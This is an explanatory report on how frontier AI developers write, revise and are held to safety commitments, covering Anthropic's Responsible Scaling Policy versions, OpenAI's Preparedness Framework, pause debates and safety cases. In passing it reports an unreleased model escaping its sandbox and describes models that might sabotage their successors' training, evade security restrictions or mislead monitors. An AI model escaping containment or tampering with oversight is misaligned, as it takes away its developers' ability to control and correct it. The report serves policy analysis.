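# How AI developers keep, and are held to, commitments to release models only when safe

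## What a release commitment is and why it is hard to keep

A release commitment is a public promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company about the conditions under which it will train, use or release a model. The most important promises come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whose models are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These promises mostly concern rare but very large harms, such as a model giving a novice effective help with a biological weapon or sabotaging the company that runs it.

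Most frontier developers now publish their commitments in a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and tests new models against them. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is committed to adding stronger safeguards, such as misuse filters, access limits, monitoring or protection against theft. If it cannot add them, it should delay the release. This is hard because delay then costs the developer money, and the developer usually decides for itself whether the commitment applies.

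### Where a developer can hold back

A developer may hold back as early as training, because even an unreleased model can do harm. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warned that such a model could leak, be stolen, or misbehave while the developer's own staff are using it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). A month later, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards.

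Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, comes next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) identifies this as the setting where sabotage by a model is most likely to matter in the near term. A model used heavily inside an AI company could tamper with its successors' training and with the evidence staff use to judge whether it is safe.

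A limited release gives the model to selected outsiders, such as vetted security researchers. Developers often accept lighter safeguards for a limited release than for a general one. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in October 2024 required intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, before the company opened a model with certain dangerous abilities to everyone. For internal use and trusted users, it required only access controls and monitoring. In a general release, anyone can reach the model through an app or a programming interface. The model still runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model.

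Publishing the weights ends that control. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies. Theft has much the same effect, which is why the seven companies in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights and agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered".

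It therefore matters which of these stages a commitment covers, because a company can meet the exact terms of a promise about public release while its staff use the same model without protections for months.

### From GPT-2 to a dozen frameworks

Developers were holding back models over safety concerns before they made formal promises to do so. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version, out of concern that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own replica. OpenAI had no published threshold for releasing GPT-2 and was relying on its judgement about that one model. It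 could delay public access only as long as others were unable or unwilling to build an equivalent.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made public commitments at the White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, report on what the models could do, and protect the weights. In the full text, which OpenAI reproduced in *Moving AI governance forward*, the clauses that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release another model as powerful as GPT-4 without those clauses applying. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Other companies signed a similar text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), that September.

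The commitments also had no clause tying the decision to release a model to its test results, so a company could find something alarming in testing and release the model anyway without breaking its word. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text left unclear whether senior staff had to see the red-team results before deciding whether to release.

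Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless measures are in place to keep the risk acceptable. In October 2023, the UK government published a list of practices that included preparing to pause if a model reached a threshold before the agreed safeguards were ready.

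Sixteen companies made a similar commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. If no mitigation can keep the risk below those thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No other joint promise by so many developers goes as far. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

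An earlier agreement had already given reason for caution about such pledges. At the UK's summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems for testing before deployment. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

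The frameworks did spread. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and in early 2026 Williams and Freund also counted twelve, Anthropic's and eleven others, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

### Five kinds of promise

These documents mix promises of very different strength, so some parts of a policy can be binding while others are not.

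An unconditional promise holds whatever anyone else does. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. This sounds absolute, but the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would follow a breach, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). It is much easier to hold Anthropic to its more modest promise to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, regardless of what its rivals do.

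Under an if-then promise, a developer takes on a duty if it finds that a model meets a stated condition. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the duty also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The word "sufficiently" is the weak point, because an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough and OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation.

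Some commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Competitors' actions can also loosen a commitment. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not rise.

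A procedural promise commits a company to certain steps but leaves the outcome open. For example, Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the overall danger from its models, every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic's models add to what other AI systems already pose. The Trust is a body separate from the shareholders that helps choose the board. An outsider can easily check whether a report appeared on time, but a company can follow every step and still make a bad decision.

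The loosest form is the public goal. Anthropic describes the aims in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress on them openly. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, 2026. The goal had a deadline and a measure of success, which many firmer-sounding promises lack, but Anthropic itself judged whether the goal had been met.

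### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose that the people who write a promise mean it. They may still break it later, and a crude piece of arithmetic helps to show why. Let *D* be what the company loses by delaying a model, *V* the weight that it puts, by its own values, on the harm it would risk by going ahead, *B* the penalty if others catch it breaking its word, and *p* the chance that they do. The company keeps the promise when

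*D* < *V* + *pB*.

Nobody can measure these quantities with any precision, but each of the usual ways for a promise to fail changes one of them.

The company makes the promise before it knows *D*, so it can agree in good faith to a condition that it later finds it cannot meet. In 2023 Anthropic tied its future models to protections, though nobody had yet worked out the ones for the higher levels of capability. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, later stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken. He also held that the highest level on the research institute RAND's security scale was not currently possible.

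The maker can also rewrite the promise, which shrinks *B*, because after a rewrite there may be no breach left to punish. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. In February 2026 it used this power to drop its commitment to pause. Revision can be fairly defended, because tests go out of date and a rule that nobody can correct may end up guarding against the wrong thing. Williams and Freund, who disliked the change at first, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company will not follow in practice. I am more critical, because a promise that lasts only until it becomes a burden gives little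 protection in the cases for which people wanted it.

Outsiders, meanwhile, often cannot tell whether the conditions of a promise have been met, which keeps *p* low. In its 2023 list, the UK government asked for thresholds so specific that several observers "with access to the same information" would agree on whether a model had met them, but outsiders rarely have that access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did receive extensive non-public data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Developers also have an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, because doing so can trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.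 Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting its policy.

Competition also raises *D*. Suppose two developers each have a model whose safeguards are not ready. Both would prefer that both wait, but whatever the other does, each has a reason to release, either to take customers from a rival that waits or to avoid losing ground to one that releases. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the industry's position to this problem, known as the prisoner's dilemma. American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Anthropic argues that stopping alone could harm safety too, because careless developers who carried on would set the pace and careful ones who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research.

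The argument deserves some suspicion because any developer can make it, including the least careful. Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", though it thought it likely enough to prepare for. Competition also doesn't always prevent a pause. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". If each company would gladly wait provided the others did, the obstacle is mistrust, which companies could ease by promising to wait if their rivals do. They would need good information about those rivals, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough.

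### Four sources of pressure

A developer's own employees can press it to keep its commitments. They see unreleased models, know when a safeguard is late, and are hard to replace. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools that would help the world "pace" AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of a pause later but did not want one now.

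Outside assessors such as METR make it more likely that somebody notices a broken promise. How much they can find out depends on their access, which the developer usually grants and can limit.

Law can punish a company for breaking its commitment. It can also bind the company's rivals, so that the company loses less by delaying a release. California, New York and the European Union have built on the voluntary frameworks in their rules for frontier AI. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements.

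Investors, insurers, customers and the courts that award damages can make a reckless release expensive, but for now much of the financial pressure encourages such releases. Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40 percent in July 2026.

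## Writing a commitment that can be checked

Employees, assessors and courts can hold a company only to what it has promised, so the drafters of a commitment have to specify what triggers the duty, which safeguard it requires, what happens if the safeguard is not ready, what exceptions apply, and who may change the wording.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made these choices differently. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has been at version 2 since April 2025, and the company is rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025.

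### The trigger

A trigger needs a description of the dangerous ability and a way to find out whether a model has it. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done otherwise, which OpenAI defines by the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons similarly compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed dates matter because a company that compared each model only with the one before could move far past the danger point in small steps without any single model reaching the threshold.

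The measurement is looser. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic" judgement on all the evidence and may ask for deeper studies. Anthropic also began with tests specified in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. This is an improvement because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but outsiders now have to judge an argument, when before they could have compared a score with a published number. Google DeepMind uses "early warning" evaluations, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels.

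The companies also have different harms in mind. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and deliberately avoids a numerical definition. OpenAI's definition is easier to apply to a particular scenario.

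### The required safeguard

A framework can list specific controls or describe the result they should achieve. Anthropic used to list controls for each of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of protections. It now finds such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that, under this approach, one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

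The policy still sets one fairly firm minimum, a promise to maintain the current protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's filters must stay at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens conversations for dangerous content. Anyone with access to both the old and new filters could check whether Anthropic had kept this promise by running the same attacks against each.

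Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff must name a measure of effectiveness, and a level it has to reach, for every safeguard they propose. But they do this separately for each deployment, and the framework gives no figure for how confident the company should be. Zach Stein-Perlman made this complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluding that the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework had set no pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell whether 91.5 percent was enough.

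OpenAI's safeguards also vary by type of danger. A model that reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks needs protection against its own misaligned behaviour before staff can use it on a large scale. The High threshold for speeding up AI research requires only security controls, although a model that reaches it might have more opportunity to interfere with its successors.

### When the safeguard is missing

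OpenAI has the strictest written rule for a missing safeguard. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025 it had not specified any, and it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that threshold.

OpenAI released Astra before updating its framework. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it reported that many Astra workloads were on hold while others that met its new security requirements continued. It also promised to "evolve" the framework. On September 1, it designated Astra as Critical under the 2025 definitions and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards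 sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI can fairly point out that it delayed parts of Astra's development, kept its largest training run on hold until August 28, and explained which protections it had added. A critic can reply that a standard published together with the verdict is a weak one, and that some development continued after August 7. The text supports both readings because it does not settle whether "might be Critical" is enough to require a halt, or where and when OpenAI must specify the missing standard. A better clause would require the company to publish the standard before the verdict and have someone else apply it.

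Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level can go on general release only after a company governance body judges its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. Anthropic once had a rule as strict as OpenAI's, but since February 2026 it has had to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its rivals.

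### Exceptions for rivals

A developer that holds back a dangerous ability may prevent little harm if another company already offers the same ability without protection. This is the argument from marginal risk, and all three companies have allowed for it.

OpenAI's formal exception lets it relax its requirements after a rival releases a less protected model, but the conditions are demanding. The company must judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, "rigorously confirm" the rival's release, announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI need not announce this step, so a careless competitor could lower the standard for safeguards without OpenAI invoking the formal exception.

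Google DeepMind's wording in February 2025 was looser still and included none of OpenAI's conditions. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and warned that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic has built the exception into the structure of its policy. The main table has one column for the company's own plans and another for more ambitious industry-wide recommendations, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. If Anthropic thinks industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and protections, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge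 when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

Three commitments that depend on rivals remain. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
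- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

So Anthropic has a duty to delay when it is alone in the lead, or when everyone near the lead is careful. It has no such duty when even one close competitor is careless, or when it cannot find out whether its competitors are careful. These last two situations are probably the most likely, and a race with a careless competitor is what people worried about when they asked for pause commitments.

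### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's board can approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company keeps old versions online and publishes marked-up comparisons for many of them, so outsiders can see what changed.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Introduced AI Safety Levels, with testing at least every three months |
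| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Separated capability thresholds from required safeguards; moved testing to every six months; added a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added one for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
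| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; added Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report; guaranteed the fully unredacted version to at least 200 staff instead of nearly everyone |

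With version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted to some breaches, which it still lists on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest tests three days late and left basic prompting techniques out of some of them, which could make a model look weaker than it was. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to show that a model could grow sixfold before reaching the threshold, a safety buffer it had promised. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and then loosened the rules it had broken on timing and on the buffer. It had reasonable grounds for loosening them, since the three-month deadline had encouraged hurried testing and nobody knew how to calculate the buffer reliably.

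The change of May 14, 2025 is harder to judge. The ASL-3 security standard protects model weights against theft. It had covered theft by all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2 widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

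Anthropic called this a "minor revision." It said the standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting unguarded help with weapons, and that these people were more likely to get that help through a jailbreak than through a stolen model. The few employees capable of theft therefore made little difference to the risk. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had rethought the threat or found the original standard too difficult.

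A waiting period would make such changes easier to trust. If the policy had said that any change weakening a safeguard would take effect only after 60 days, and never apply to a model already in testing, Anthropic would have had to announce the change in March, meet the old standard, or delay Opus 4. The policy has a milder protection for the Frontier Safety Roadmap, where Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious simply because it cannot reach them. The clause on changing the policy itself includes no similar protection.

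### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's commitment to pause had an exception even before February 24, 2026. A footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate. Version 3.0 made this exception the normal arrangement.

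Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that a company acting alone does not lower the total risk, an argument also found in the policy. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

How well this argument works depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever model provides it, so one company's restraint achieves little while an equally capable, unguarded model is available. Sabotage by a developer's own model is different, because each developer adds a separate danger. If four developers each ran an independent 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3.9 percent, falling to about 3.0 percent if one of them stopped. To conclude that stopping is useless, Karnofsky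 must also claim that the others would become more dangerous without the careful company, perhaps because safety research would suffer or standards would slip. This is plausible but much harder to establish, and a company has an obvious interest in believing it about itself.

Karnofsky's other argument concerns the incentive to find that a model is just below a threshold. Anthropic's experience shows how much room there was to do this. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To its credit, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It replaced the whole system two weeks later.

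Critics on the forum LessWrong and elsewhere thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if somebody else released one first. Mowshowitz reported some observers had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The change also raised the question of why other companies should make a promise that Anthropic could not. In a second post on the new policy, Mowshowitz added that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Mowshowitz thought the new text was so flexible that its exact wording deserved less attention than usual.

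Williams and Freund, who preferred honesty to promises that can't be kept, were less hostile. They valued the new Risk Reports and Roadmaps but noted that these still relied largely on Anthropic's account of itself. They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

The critics are right that people lost a commitment they had been told they could count on, even if Karnofsky is right that the company would have struggled to honour it. As a middle course, Anthropic could have promised to delay any model without adequate safeguards for a fixed period, say 60 days, whatever its rivals did, and to state publicly what was missing. Because the delay would be limited, the company could be more confident of keeping the promise, and anyone could check whether it had waited the full period.

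### A worked example: automated AI research

The trigger that Anthropic has rewritten the most is the one for AI that can do, or greatly speed up, the work of AI researchers. Such a system could make every other danger arrive before the safeguards against it.

In October 2024, Anthropic set this threshold at systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels, fully automating entry-level research work and, higher up, dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified the pace in version 3.1.

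A model meets the current threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic no longer has a threshold for entry-level research work, but it accepts that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

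"Double the rate" means that two normal years of progress happen in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective scale then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it grows in a year by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18, because growth compounds. In general, if normal progress multiplies effective scale by *g* each year, progress at *r* times the normal rate multiplies it by *g*<sup>*r*</sup>.

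The difference between crossing and not crossing the threshold can therefore be small. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used unpublished figures in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. With the policy's illustrative numbers, that would mean growth of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times at the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be confident about a gap that small.

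The choice of baseline also matters. To meet the threshold, the current pace of progress must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress would by now have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, but AI tools keep it at the old factor of 9. AI has then doubled the rate, since each year brings what would otherwise take two (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold has not been met because progress is no faster than before. Version 3.4 made this explicit. Anthropic reasons that steady progress is not a sign of the runaway acceleration it wants to detect. This is reasonable, but a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without setting off this part of the trigger.

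OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement comes much later. It requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a jump of one model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Using calendar time makes the threshold somewhat easier to check. But OpenAI calls the second test a "lagging indicator", since the company would not have to act on it until after several months of very fast progress.

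Anthropic can act sooner because its threshold covers progress that it expects. Zinner traced the company's change of position through successive versions of the prospectus for its planned share sale. The version of November 2, 2026, warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, the company published a system card judging, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, although it had not observed the required acceleration in current ones.

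These statements are compatible, because one concerns a particular model and the other the company's direction. But Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Outsiders learned that it had crossed the threshold but did not get the evidence needed to check this.

The announcement put a set of Anthropic's own plans into effect. The company must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, and systematically test its models' alignment. It must also make its internal search for jailbreaks better than its bug bounty programme. Anthropic had already met its roadmap goal in this area for chemical and biological weapons. It has to report on all of these plans, subject to outside review. The industry-wide recommendations for this threshold go much further, and include security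 that could withstand the strongest plausible attackers and controls that even the chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic recommends these measures but has not promised to adopt them on its own.

The announcement did not automatically require a pause either. Anthropic must pause only in the situations involving rivals, and each of those depends on a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the threshold. Its November determination, however, rested on a trend and on models still to come. If one of those models is imminent and no competitor is close, Anthropic must delay until it can make its strong argument for safety, but it may not have to if a competitor is close. In the filing, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic does not settle whether it must delay and is still "evaluating the implications" of having met its own threshold.

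On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. A pause made on that basis has no set conditions for ending, so Anthropic can lift it at its own discretion.

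## Deciding on a release inside the company

To apply the policy, someone at the company has to judge whether each model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives who are also responsible for the company's commercial success make the final decision. A board committee oversees their decisions at OpenAI, and the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust do so at Anthropic.

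### From training to release at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, a new model much stronger than the company's last goes through three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before moving it to the next stage, and may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence is insufficient, according to a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

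During research, OpenAI runs the model only in sealed environments without internet access, because it does not yet trust the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Meanwhile, under the Preparedness Framework, staff test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, using the highest settings and the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could do with the model. The company treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find better techniques. A head of preparedness in the Safety Systems organisation leads the technical side of this work, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported when OpenAI was hiring for the post.

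Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and may first ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies by outside experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each to a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, request more testing, or reject the safeguards and propose better ones or a different kind of deployment. It must try to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. This is reasonable because the group could otherwise hold up every minor update, but it also gives the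 group a reason to ask for less when the evidence is unclear.

Before staff use the model in their work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction, while others replay past coding tasks to see how the model tends to behave. After this review, the model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk, so the review deserves as much attention as the one before public release.

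For a general release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and attacks the safeguards with automated tools. It also reviews the alerts its monitors raised while staff used the model, and it brings in outside testers for its most capable models. The leadership then makes the final decision, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI publishes its reasons for releasing a major model, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

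It is less clear when the Safety Advisory Group must be involved. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group "may" check the decision at each stage, but the Preparedness Framework requires the group's assessment whenever a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers. The group also decides, in unclear cases, whether the framework covers a model, so an update that nobody refers to it could be released without its review.

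OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements, also requires the company to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is one of the more useful rules in either framework, because staff would then know when to reopen a decision. If OpenAI justifies a release by pointing to its filters, for instance, it should record how effective a jailbreak would have to be to undermine the decision.

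### What a safety case contains

A Safeguards Report is close to a safety case, a document that regulators and engineers have long used for hazardous systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case makes an argument about deploying a system in a given context. Writers of a safety case start with the conclusion they want to establish, break it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence.

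OpenAI's framework suggests three ways to support the claim that releasing a model will not significantly help novices make biological weapons. The company might argue that malicious users cannot get past the model's refusals, which testers can check by trying to do so themselves. It might argue that monitors would catch such users before they do serious damage, in which case it needs to know how often the monitors miss an attack and how long a response takes. Or it might give the dangerous abilities only to people it has good reason to trust, in which case the quality of its vetting matters most.

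The case for a model that might itself cause harm needs different claims. The developer could argue that the model cannot carry out a harmful plan alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would stop it, or that it has no access to anything it could use to do damage. Setting out the argument this way, rather than listing good test scores, helps reviewers find its weakest part. If the argument depends entirely on monitors that read the model's written reasoning, reviewers can ask how the company knows that the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

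In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) describes how safety engineers normally build such an argument. They first draw a boundary around the system, which should include the risks they are responsible for and exclude things they cannot control. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, assess the possible harms and reduce them. This work continues from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

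Long, a doctoral student working among safety researchers at the University of York, doubts that anyone yet knows how to do this for highly capable AI. One difficulty is that engineers usually argue that a system is safe under defined conditions, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Another is that engineers usually concentrate on harm from intended use, whereas much of the danger from a frontier model comes from people trying to misuse it. Long thinks that anyone applying the method will soon face unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work, which safety engineering alone cannot answer.

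In its guidelines of September 2026, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. An aircraft maker can learn a good deal about a new wing from the ones it has already tested, but a new AI model may have abilities or ways of failing that its predecessors lacked, so their safety record is weaker evidence.

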